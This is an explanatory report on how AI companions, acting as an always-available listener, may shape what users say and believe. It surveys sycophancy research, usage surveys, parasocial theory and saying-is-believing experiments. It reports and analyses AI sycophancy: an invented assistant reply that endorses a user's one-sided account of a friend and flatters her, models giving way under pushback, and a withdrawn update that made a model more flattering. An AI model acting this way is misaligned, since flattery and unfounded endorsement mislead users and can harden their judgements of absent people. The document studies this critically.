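# AI companions as an attentive audience and their effects on what users say, believe and value

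## What it means to have an AI as an audience

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for company, emotional support or personal talk. Some companies sell products for this purpose alone, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts too when people confide in it. Both kinds give users an attentive audience, meaning a listener that is always available, responds to everything they say and shows interest in them. Researchers have begun to ask whether regular talk with such a listener changes what people say, believe and value.

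In an invented but ordinary case, Dana writes to an assistant late one night that her friend Priya has cancelled their weekend away for the second time, that she sent Priya a long message calling her selfish, and that Priya has not answered for a week. The assistant replies in seconds that a week of silence must hurt and that anyone would feel let down after two cancelled trips. It adds that Dana was right to send the message, that Priya plainly doesn't take the friendship seriously, and that speaking up took rare honesty.

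The reply combines four things that people often confuse. Mentioning the silence and the two cancellations shows attention, and calling the hurt understandable shows acceptance of feelings. The remarks about Priya's motives and Dana's message are endorsement, because they treat a claim as true and an action as right. The phrase "rare honesty" is flattery, because nothing in Dana's account supports the praise.

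A friend could give Dana attention and accept her hurt without endorsing anything, by saying, "That sounds miserable. Did she say why she cancelled?" Endorsement can be justified too, since it would be accurate to call Priya unreliable if she really had cancelled twice on a whim. But the assistant has only Dana's side. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic's study of conversations with its own assistant, gives a similar example, in which a model agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side.

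The word "validation" is ambiguous because people use it both for accepting a feeling and for endorsing a view. Users do seem to notice a difference. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, found that 55% of people who use AI for personal purposes agree that it validates their feelings, while 35% say it at times agrees with them too much. Pure validation has a narrower meaning than either sense: replies that only affirm, with no question, new information or disagreement. Friends often send such replies, but a human listener who never sends any other kind is much less common.

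### Sycophancy and its types

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter the user without good reason. Early research mostly tested it on factual questions, by having a user state a wrong answer and checking whether the model agreed. That method is of little use in Dana's case, where there is no established correct answer.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider definition of sycophancy, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. Under this definition, a model is sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding anything that would challenge them. The definition covers the three older types, listed first in the table below, and adds four that don't require a factual error. The examples in the table apply each type to Dana.

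| Type | What the model does | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Shifts its assessment to match the user's stated preference | Rates her message highly once she says she is proud of it |
| Answer | Matches the user's opinion at the cost of accuracy | Agrees that a "delivered" mark proves Priya read the message |
| Mimicry | Repeats a mistake in the user's text | Repeats a wrong date that the pasted messages contradict |
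| Validation | Affirms the user's emotions and perspective, even where this does harm | Tells her she is right to feel betrayed |
| Indirectness | Hedges where clear guidance is called for | Lists considerations when she asks whether to apologise |
| Framing | Accepts a doubtful premise | Gives tips on handling selfish friends |
| Moral | Sides with whoever is speaking | Tells Dana she did no wrong, and would tell Priya the same |

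Cheng and colleagues mostly measure excess validation, indirectness and framing by subtracting the share of human replies that show the behaviour from the share of a model's replies that do. A score of zero means that the model affirms as often as people do, and the models they tested generally scored well above zero. But many of the human replies came from strangers on Reddit, some of them on a board where people ask whether they behaved badly. Dana's sister would probably be gentler than those strangers. A high validation score may therefore partly reflect ordinary kindness. Cheng and colleagues call the human baseline pragmatic and say that the right amount of affirmation depends on context.

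The measure of moral sycophancy avoids this problem. The researchers took quarrels in which forum readers had sided with the person posting, had a model rewrite each story from the other party's point of view, and gave both versions to the model being tested. Both harsh and lenient models can pass, as long as they don't tell both parties to the same quarrel that they were not at fault.

### Why models lean towards agreement

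Part of the cause lies in training. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it with human ratings: people see two replies to the same message and choose the better one, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. In a common version of the method, the developer fits a second model that gives every reply a score, *r*, such that

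P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Even a mild preference for agreement among raters is enough to make an assistant more agreeable. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, the agreeable reply scores about 0.4 higher. Training pushes the assistant towards higher scores, so this small margin pushes it towards agreement whenever agreeing is an option.

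Cheng and colleagues found that collections of such ratings reward social sycophancy. Raters may have picked those replies partly because they were warmer or better written, so the finding doesn't show that people liked the agreement itself. This makes little difference to training, because the model learns from whatever the chosen replies have in common. Ratings by ordinary users can have the same effect as those by paid raters, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model markedly more flattering.

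Anthropic found its model more likely to give way when users pushed back. The company suggests that staying neutral is hard for a model that is trained to be helpful and empathetic and has only one side of the story. Developers can also train models to resist this pressure. Anthropic built practice scenarios from the ways users push back and had a second copy of the model grade the replies.

### How an AI differs from a human listener

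An AI combines several features that are hard to find together in one person, though people have always had sympathetic listeners and many friends flatter.

An AI companion is available at any hour. One respondent, in written answers published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, described AI as "an entity with no schedule conflicts". Dana can bring up the quarrel at midnight, at breakfast and again at lunch. A friend would be tired of hearing about it by then, and if the friend showed it, Dana could tell that she was going round in circles.

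Many systems also keep a memory of earlier conversations. A system's record of Priya normally comes only from Dana, whereas a friend also remembers things about Priya that Dana never said. If Dana told the system in March that Priya was unreliable, it may bring that up in June as background.

An AI has no needs that the user must meet, so the user never has to ask how its week went or listen to its bad news. Some respondents like this very much, and one praised AI for having no ego and nothing to prove. Another thought something was missing, because giving to others is an important part of a real relationship.

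The assistant also has no reputation at stake among the people Dana knows. A friend who tells Dana to cut Priya off and turns out to be badly wrong will be reminded of it for years. The company behind the assistant has a public reputation, but one piece of advice about Priya is unlikely to affect it.

An AI companion has no ties to the user's other friends. This helps with privacy, and one respondent valued being able to discuss family matters without putting relatives "on high alert". But it also removes a check that mutual friends can provide. If the user falls out with a friend, someone close to both might know that the friend's father is ill, or might simply want the two of them to make up.

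### How many people use AI this way

Estimates of how many people use chatbots depend heavily on which use a survey asks about. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, a nationally representative sample from Pew Research Center's standing panel. About half used chatbots. In the same survey, 10% of all adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

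Elon University classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", which looks far higher than Pew's figure. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), the polling firm YouGov screened a matched online sample of 4,031 adults in May 2026 and found 1,000 who qualified. People qualified if they had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which was amusing or entertaining themselves. Two thirds of the group had used it for that purpose. Only 32% had discussed their feelings with AI and 20% had turned to it when lonely, or roughly 9% and 5% of adult internet users. Those numbers are close to Pew's, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the definition. The survey also supports counting general assistants as companions, since 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around conversation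 with invented characters.

Younger people report more AI companionship. In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland. According to FingerLakes1.com's *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), the researchers questioned 15,925 people between late May and late August, interviewing random samples face to face in two countries and using non-random online samples in the other 14. The 33% is less reliable than Pew's figures because young people who join online panels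 may well be keener on chatbots than their classmates.

Personal conversation seems rare when researchers count messages instead of people. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025 and found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts "Expressing", a broader class that includes play and exploration, at 11%. Neither figure quite covers messages like Dana's. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines Expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action, so if she ended her message with "was I wrong?", it would probably count as "Asking". Anthropic looked for requests for personal guidance in a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Around 6% of the conversations included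 one, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of the total.

A small share of messages can still come from a lot of people. By July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT, and someone who asks it for fifty recipes and sends one message about a failing marriage has still confided in it.

### What could change in the user

These conversations might change Dana's beliefs, attitudes or moral judgements. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that Priya cancelled on purpose. Researchers measure beliefs by asking people whether a statement is true or how likely they think it is. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view, in this case of Priya, and researchers usually record it on a scale from very negative to very positive. Attitude extremity is the distance from the middle of that scale. A moral judgement is a verdict on whether an act,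 such as sending the message, was wrong. Studies measure it by asking people to rate an act or say who was at fault.

Values are the lasting principles by which a person judges what matters, such as loyalty or independence. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires that mention no particular dispute. In Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be loyal to friends, and rate how much each person is like them. To show that values have changed, a researcher needs to measure them more than once, preferably months apart, and find a shift in matters unrelated to the original conversation. Dana could value loyalty as much as before and still decide that Priya deserved the message, perhaps even because she values loyalty.

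Self-reports about authenticity don't show whether users' values have changed. Rainie and Husser asked users whether their conversations with AI reflect their real values and beliefs. The answers concern whether users express the values they hold at the time, so someone whose values had drifted over a year could sincerely answer yes at both the start and the end of that year.

Well-being, which includes loneliness, mood and satisfaction with life, is also a separate outcome. Most of the longer studies of AI companions measure it rather than values. In the same month, Dana could feel less lonely and grow more certain that Priya wronged her.

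### Trials, surveys and the size of an effect

In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The AI may have made them lonelier, lonely people may seek out AI, or something else, such as a recent move, may lead to both. The researchers said their findings could not tell these explanations apart. No survey that questions people only once can, because it records them after they have made their own choices. A survey with a good sample does, however, describe a whole population.

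In a trial, researchers change something and observe what follows. Suppose 200 people have each quarrelled with a friend, and a computer randomly assigns half of them to an assistant that always agrees and half to one that asks questions. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should start out about equally lonely, stubborn and fond of their friends, and should also be similar in ways that nobody thought to measure. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would readily produce, the difference between the assistants is the likely cause. But the volunteers may be unusual, the conversations may be artificial, and an effect seen after ten minutes may disappear within days. A trial that compared an agreeing assistant with no conversation at all would also mix the effect of agreement with the effect of having any listener.

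To compare results across different scales, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s.

Suppose the 200 people rate how right they were in the quarrel from 1 to 7. The group with the agreeing assistant averages 5.0, the other group averages 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.25. Then *d* is 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that a random person from the first group would feel more in the right than a random person from the second about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The figure is 56% for a *d* of 0.2 and 71% for 0.8, so even with a large effect, many people go against the trend.

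## Parasocial bonds with AI, and what people tell it

Researchers who study AI companions often borrow a theory from the early years of television. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956) how hosts and announcers made audiences feel they knew them. A host looked into the camera, made small talk and carried on as if the viewer had answered, and the viewer took the role of the other person in the conversation. Horton and Wohl called this parasocial interaction. Their most extreme example was a radio programme, *The Lonesome Gal*, in which an unnamed woman spoke to lonely men as though each were her sweetheart. Thousands of people wrote to her, and some proposed marriage.

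She didn't know that any particular listener existed. The men could switch her off or find another programme, but nothing they said at home could change what she said next. Horton and Wohl thought this was typical, and described the bond as "controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". They didn't regard it as an illness. Spicker notes in a blog post about AI companions that Horton and Wohl thought such bonds gave comfort and companionship, but saw a problem when the bond replaced a person's other relationships instead of adding to them.

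Later researchers separated parasocial interaction, which ends with the broadcast, from the parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond that continues between broadcasts. *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media*, a paper on measuring these bonds, still treats one-sidedness as what distinguishes them from romance or mentoring.

### Media figures and changes of attitude

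People get some benefit from parasocial bonds. *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* (Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues, 2024) reports studies with 3,085 people in all. Participants rated their favourite YouTube creators as better than acquaintances at meeting their emotional needs, but not as good as the people closest to them. *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes*, which pools 17 studies, links stronger bonds with influencers to both good and bad outcomes. The links to good outcomes, such as well-being, are generally stronger.

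Such bonds may also change what people think. *COVID-19 messages in sponsored social media posts* cites earlier studies in which people with a stronger parasocial bond found an influencer more credible and thought better of the brands in sponsored posts. But trust may come before the bond. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, a review of 281 studies, lists credibility and trustworthiness among the things that explain how strong a bond is.

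Research on prejudice gives better evidence that media figures can change attitudes. Edward Schiappa, Peter Gregg and Dean Hewes proposed in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis* (2005) that getting to know members of a minority on television can reduce prejudice, much as meeting them in person can. In one of their studies, students watched *Six Feet Under*, a drama with gay characters, and reported less prejudice towards gay men afterwards. *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* (2020), by John Banas, Elena Bessarabova and Zachary Massey, pooled the research and found that positive contact through media was associated with less prejudice (a correlation of −0.23) and negative contact with more (0.31). These are moderate effects (Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.5 and 0.65). The analysis also covered cases where viewers watch someone from their own group befriend a member of another group,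 so the correlations don't isolate the effect of a bond with a character.

These are attitudes towards groups of people, and a viewer could become less prejudiced without changing their values. The direction of the change also depended on what the programme showed. *Six Feet Under* showed students lives that many of them knew little about. An AI companion that agrees with everything Dana says about Priya repeats her own account to her, so the research on prejudice gives no reason to expect that being fond of it would broaden her view of Priya.

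### Does the idea fit an AI that answers?

An AI companion differs from the Lonesome Gal on the points Horton and Wohl stressed. It replies to what the user has just said, may keep a record of earlier conversations, and adapts. If Dana tells it to stop taking her side, its next reply will probably be different.

According to Harvard's D3 Institute, the researcher Julian De Freitas argues that people can form psychological attachments to AI because it gives them personal, empathetic responses that a celebrity or an object cannot. The institute also describes a study in which users of Replika, an app that gives each user a companion character, rated the character as closer to them than anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked the assistant below their human relationships.

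Other researchers emphasise that the bond is still one-sided. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) calls the bond an attachment but defines it as non-reciprocal. Andree Hartanto and colleagues at Singapore Management University (SMU) kept the term "parasocial relationships" for a systematic review of bonds with AI. According to SMU, they identified benefits including emotional support and enjoyment, and risks including emotional dependence and commercial persuasion.

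Control is also still one-sided, but a company now holds it instead of a performer. A developer can change or withdraw a character overnight, even if users object. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* reviews research on the distress some users report after such changes, and warns that the evidence shows associations rather than causes.

*Loneliness to consumption intention* takes a middle position, treating companion apps as an extension of parasocial interaction and suggesting that personal replies in real time make the bond feel more mutual. This seems a sensible way to keep the word "parasocial", provided that "one-sided" refers to what each party has at stake, since the conversation plainly goes both ways.

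A larger gap in the theory is that Horton and Wohl's audience sat and listened, whereas Dana does much of the talking and the AI is her audience. A theory of how listeners come to trust a performer may help explain why she believes what the assistant tells her about Priya, but it explains very little about what happens to her own opinion when she tells the story for the fifth time.

### Attachment and addiction

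Feeling close to an AI companion does not establish an attachment in the psychologist's sense, which usually means that a person turns to the attachment figure when frightened or upset, feels more secure for having it there and suffers when separated from it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people can form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, and they describe a wide spectrum of involvement, but they conclude that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Twelve studies are not many, and better ones could find otherwise.

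Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, covers eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Five of them used addiction frameworks even though they examined something closer to attachment. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound category. Research on media figures offers little help, since only one of the 59 studies that Li, Wang and Tan (2026) reviewed in *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures’ Audiences* dealt with parasocial attachment.

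### What parasocial feelings predicted among companion users

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tried to trace how the bond forms. They surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI and tested a chain with four links:

how the user sees the AI → parasocial experience → engagement and disclosure → attachment and dependence

The researchers had several measures for each link, which made 840 possible chains. Nearly all of them were statistically significant.

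That result is a little suspect because each person rated everything in the same survey. Someone who was very keen on their companion would score high at every link, making the whole chain look sound. The researchers also swapped the two middle links, putting disclosure before parasocial experience, and about half of the chains still held. People may well come to feel close to an AI because they have already told it so much.

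A second analysis is more informative because it compared the measures at each link while holding the others constant. Among users' perceptions of their AI, only agency (the apparent ability to do things like think, plan and remember) consistently predicted parasocial experience. How human the AI seemed did not consistently predict it.

The researchers used two standard parasocial scales. One measures mutual awareness, with items such as whether the user felt that the AI "knew I was there". The other measures something closer to friendship, such as whether the user felt as comfortable with the AI as with a friend. Only the friendship scale consistently predicted how much users engaged and disclosed, and engagement in turn predicted attachment and dependence. The awareness scale may also mean something different for chatbots than for television. A chatbot responds to what the user types, so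 a user who feels that it knows she is there may just be describing this, whereas a television viewer who feels the same about a host is mistaken.

For their second study, Hwang and colleagues built a plain chatbot, Study Bot, on GPT-4.1 and instructed it to listen and reply briefly. They asked users of AI companions to chat with it once a week for four weeks. Of the 110 people who completed the first week, 84 completed the last. The table shows how far Study Bot's average ratings fell below those of participants' own companions, in points on a seven-point scale.

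| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual awareness | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Friendship | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

None of the gaps in mutual awareness was statistically significant. Study Bot, a chatbot not specially designed for companionship, gave people about the same sense of being noticed as the companion they had chosen. Participants felt less friendship toward Study Bot. They also said that what they told it was less intimate, although that gap had nearly halved by the last week.

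Hwang and colleagues take the narrowing gaps after the second week as a sign that companionship can develop within a month. Some companionship probably did develop, but they also say that less engaged participants were more likely to drop out, which could raise the later averages even if nobody's feelings changed. Their measure of dependence, adapted from a scale for Facebook addiction, may also capture ordinary attachment, since one item asks whether users could see themselves becoming restless or troubled without their companion. The study did not measure users' opinions or values.

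### Telling a machine what one would not tell a person

Experiments on self-disclosure (telling someone personal facts, thoughts or feelings) support the idea that people open up more to a machine, at least in some settings. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had participants answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the character and others that a human did. Those who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of disclosing and less effort to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

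Less fear of judgement is an obvious explanation that fits the results, but they don't prove it. The experimenters changed what people believed about the operator, and someone who thinks no human is listening also has no reason to worry about boring or upsetting anyone. *Human 2.0*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a survey in which people who feared social judgement were more likely to rely too heavily on AI friends. That also fits the explanation, but loneliness was associated with overreliance too. However, one study in the review of problematic use describes people who felt uncomfortable because an AI seemed to be judging them.

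Opening up to a machine may do people as much good as opening up to a person. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) had 98 people talk about either feelings or facts with a partner that was supposedly a chatbot or a person. A human actually wrote every reply. Talking about feelings had similar benefits whichever partner people thought they had, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

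The Imagining the Digital Future Center has published selected written answers from people who said they tell AI things they would not tell other people. The answers cover sex, illness, debts, infidelity and things the writers are ashamed of, and many mention judgement. Others give different reasons. One person cries to AI to avoid bothering a husband, friends and family, and another dislikes gossip and so won't discuss relatives with anyone who might know them. A person with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hides them from a therapist, more from fear of being sent to hospital than of being judged. The therapist therefore lacks information that could be vital.

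The answers can't show how common any of this is, because people had to say yes to the question and then choose to write something, and the Center picked which answers to publish. Some respondents saw the flaw themselves, and one asked, "if I don't tell other people why would I tell it to you?"

Some respondents tell AI opinions rather than secrets, including political beliefs they consider too controversial to share, a hatred of religion, and ideas that one of them calls horrible. The survey doesn't show whether they held these views before they began talking to AI, or whether the views hardened once they had somewhere to express them. One respondent uses AI for things "I haven't decided about that I am just exploring". This could help the respondent think more freely, or it could lead to a firm opinion sooner than talking to a sceptical friend would.

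### Performing for a machine

People can also become more guarded when they think a machine is listening. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with more than 13,000 participants, of how people present themselves to an assessor, as in a job application. Participants emphasised their analytical side and played down their intuition and emotions more when they expected an AI to assess them than when they expected a human. The researchers traced this to a belief that AI values analysis more highly, and the effect weakened when they got people to question that belief.

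This is almost the opposite of what Lucas and colleagues found, but people in the two situations expect the machine to do different things with their words. If Dana applies for a job and software will score her answers, she has a reason to sound logical. Talking to an AI companion late at night, with nothing to win or lose, she can admit that she is jealous of Priya's other friends. The two situations can overlap. One of the Center's respondents told an AI embarrassing childhood stories to get it "to understand me better", so he or she was also choosing what to say for its effect on the listener. A user who believes that an assistant remembers everything, or that its maker might read the conversation, could start to behave a little more like a job applicant.

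### Which chatbot young adolescents prefer

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, asked 284 parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15, to read two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, the student is upset because classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot says that it cares, that it is proud of the student and that it will always be there to listen. The "transparent" chatbot is kind but gives more informational replies, and mentions that AI does not have feelings. Both chatbots accept the student's feelings and encourage the student to speak to the group.

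Among children who chose one style or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. For parents, who were choosing for their child, the figures were 53% and 29%. Another 27 children did not want to talk to either chatbot.

The children felt emotionally closer to the relational chatbot, rating their closeness to it 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for the other style, and they trusted it more. The difference in helpfulness ratings was not statistically significant, which is why the researchers say the children found both styles similarly helpful. But the average ratings were 4.3 and 3.9, a wider gap than the one for trust, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the styles were equally helpful.

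Children who preferred the relational style were more anxious and, according to their parents, had poorer family relationships than those who preferred the transparent style. Both differences were about half a standard deviation or slightly more, but only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot. The comparison also can't show that warm chatbots make children anxious, because the children had only just read the conversations.

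The preferences are even weaker evidence about values. A child can prefer a chatbot because it sounds kind without adopting its ideas about how to treat people, and nobody in the study talked with either chatbot themselves. The chatbots also differed in more than warmth. The transparent one suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas without meaning to, while the relational one told the student that their ideas "matter so much" and didn't explain the classmates' behaviour. Some children may have preferred the relational one for its warmth, and others because it didn't defend the classmates.

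## What experiments on human listeners show

Dana probably tells the story of the cancelled weekends differently to different people. She dwells on the second cancellation when talking to her sister, who never liked Priya, but remembers to tell a mutual friend that Priya offered to reschedule. Psychologists call it audience tuning when speakers shape a message to fit what they think the listener believes. Most of it is ordinary tact, but experiments since the 1970s suggest that it also affects speakers, whose own memories and judgements drift towards the version they told. Researchers call this the saying-is-believing effect.

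### Describing Michael to Armin

E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes introduced the experiment in *Saying Is Believing* (1978). *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) reports a version with 65 students at the University of Cologne.

Each student had to describe a man called Michael, without naming him, to another volunteer called Armin. Armin supposedly knew Michael and would try to pick him out from a group of about 30 people. The experimenter mentioned in passing to half the students that Armin seemed to like Michael, and to the other half that he didn't seem to like him.

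The students then read a short essay about Michael. Its six passages described behaviour that was equally easy to interpret kindly or unkindly, so one reader might find Michael adventurous and another reckless. After writing their descriptions, the students spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. The experimenter then came back and told them whether Armin had identified Michael. Finally, the students wrote down as much of the original essay as they could remember, word for word if possible.

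Two coders, who didn't know what each student had heard about Armin, rated the descriptions and the students' recollections of the essay from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). The descriptions leaned towards Armin's opinion, averaging 1.00 when he liked Michael and −0.86 when he didn't. Among students who heard that Armin had identified Michael, the recollections leaned the same way, averaging 0.84 and −0.63, even though all of these students had read the same essay.

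The gap in recall is very large, with a Cohen's *d* of 1.23. It looks smaller on the coders' own scale, where 0.84 is a mild slant. Each group also had only about 16 students, and small experiments that find an effect often overstate its size.

Knowing what Armin thinks does not seem to be enough to produce the bias. Higgins and Rholes found a bias in people who wrote a message and first tried to recall the essay two weeks later, but not in people who expected to write a message and never did.

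### When the effect disappears

When students heard that Armin had failed to identify Michael, the bias in their recall vanished. This suggests that rehearsal alone doesn't explain the bias. Students may rehearse the flattering details while writing a slanted description and forget the others, but they had already written their descriptions when they heard that Armin had failed.

Echterhoff and colleagues attribute the effect to shared reality, the sense that another person shares one's view of something and feelings about it. A student who hears that Armin recognised Michael from the description has some reason to think it was accurate, and one who hears that he didn't has a reason to doubt it.

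A simpler possible explanation was that bad news had discouraged students from repeating what they wrote, so the researchers gave no feedback in their second experiment. Instead, they told some of the 66 students that Armin was a fellow university student and the rest that Armin was a trainee hairdresser. Students in an earlier test had felt they had little in common with trainee hairdressers. The table shows the average recall rating in both experiments.

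| What students heard about Armin | Armin liked Michael | Armin disliked Michael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| He identified Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| He failed to identify Michael | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| He was a fellow student | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| He was a trainee hairdresser | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Students tuned their descriptions to Armin both when he was a fellow student and when he was a hairdresser, but the effect on their memories was statistically significant only for the fellow student. They tuned somewhat less to the hairdresser, which could explain part of this difference but probably not all of it, since the gap in recall was about half as large as the gap in descriptions for the fellow student and only about a fifth as large for the hairdresser.

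Students also said how much they trusted Armin's judgement of other people. Those who trusted it more showed more bias, and students overall trusted the fellow student more than the hairdresser. The test of whether trust explained the difference in bias between the two fell just short of significance (p = 0.09), but a third experiment again linked trust to the bias.

Without feedback, 64 of the 66 students assumed that Armin had identified Michael. People seem to assume that a listener has understood them unless something suggests otherwise.

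Whether slanting a description biases the speaker's memory also depends on the speaker's motive. In *How Communication Goals Determine When Audience Tuning Biases Memory* (2008), Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues gave some people other reasons to slant their descriptions, such as earning money or entertaining the audience. These people slanted their descriptions at least as much as others did, but their memories stayed unbiased. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, though. Echterhoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explicitly telling people to describe someone in the audience's terms removed the bias from their impressions of him but not from their memories.

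### Does the effect replicate, and does typing matter?

*How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* comes closest to a failed replication. The researchers were interested in messages to large audiences, such as online product recommendations. They did not find the usual overall effect of the audience's attitude on what people wrote or thought afterwards. An effect appeared only when people considered the audience trustworthy and thought it shared a single view. The researchers point out that they deliberately included audiences without these qualities. That is a fair defence and fits the hairdresser result, but each added condition makes the theory harder to prove wrong.

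People mostly type to AI companions, so it would help to know whether the effect also occurs in typed conversation. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) reports an experiment with 70 students in Tianjin, China. Each student described one person by typing and another face to face. The listener, who was working with the experimenters, supposedly either liked or disliked the people described. The researchers then measured how far each student's recall was from neutral on a scale from −5 to +5.

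When the listener liked the person, recall was further from neutral after talking face to face (3.17) than after typing (1.76), but the reverse was true when the listener disliked the person (0.78 face to face, 2.10 typing). The researchers conclude that online communication encourages negative bias, because people who can't see each other feel less bound by social norms.

A more useful reading seems to be that typing made students' memories of people more negative in general but did not weaken the listener's influence. Students remembered people more favourably after talking face to face, whatever the listener thought. If recall leaned the listener's way on average, as the overall results indicate, the gap between listeners who liked the person and listeners who disliked them was nearly four points in both settings.

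The comparison has other problems. The face-to-face listener could smile, frown and gesture, while the online listener could not react. Students also expected to exchange ratings and give an interview after the face-to-face conversation, which may have made them more polite about the person they were describing. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that typing protects people from the effect.

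### When the listener agrees afterwards

Armin had an opinion before the student wrote anything, but Dana's assistant first heard of Priya when Dana complained about her, and it then agreed with Dana. A closer comparison to Dana's case is an experiment in which people form their own judgement and a partner then confirms or disputes it.

*If you agree with me, it must be true* (Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff, 2026) reports four such experiments with 1,342 people. Participants chose between pairs of job applicants, supposedly alongside another participant called Mike, who was really a computer program. In the first two experiments, each applicant came with a photograph and a description containing two good and two bad points, so neither was obviously better. After each of five choices, participants saw whom Mike had picked. He agreed with one group on four of the five choices and with the other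 group on only one.

Participants then saw the applicants' faces again and quickly decided which of two traits, one positive and one negative, suited each face better. In the first experiment, people with an agreeing partner picked the positive trait 84% of the time for applicants they had chosen and 76% of the time for those they had rejected. People with a disagreeing partner picked it 78% of the time for both. Mike's agreement led people to distinguish more between the applicants they had chosen and those they had rejected, even though he gave no arguments or new information.

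The difference between the groups was fairly small, with a *d* of 0.44 in the first experiment, 0.28 in the second and 0.25 in the third. In the third experiment, agreement affected only judgements of traits relevant to the job, such as competence, and not of traits such as sentimentality. This suggests that agreement strengthened a particular judgement rather than improving the overall impression of the chosen applicants.

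Agreement had a far larger effect on how people felt about Mike. In the first experiment, those with an agreeing partner rated their sense of shared reality at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 2.6 for the others. They also trusted his opinion more (5.6 against 3.4). But the sense of shared reality was only weakly correlated with how sharply people separated the applicants, so it may not be the main cause of that separation.

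None of the groups had a partner who withheld his opinion, so the results could mean that agreement strengthens an impression, that disagreement weakens it, or both. This is a serious gap for anyone thinking about AI companions, because the practical alternative to agreeing with a user is often to ask a neutral question rather than to object.

### Becoming the person one presents

Research on identity shift suggests that how speakers describe themselves can also change how they see themselves. In *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments* (2008), Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock asked students to present themselves as either extraverted or introverted, some on a public blog and others in a private document. Afterwards, students who had played an extravert on the blog rated themselves as more extraverted than those who had played an introvert there. The role made no significant difference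 among students who wrote privately.

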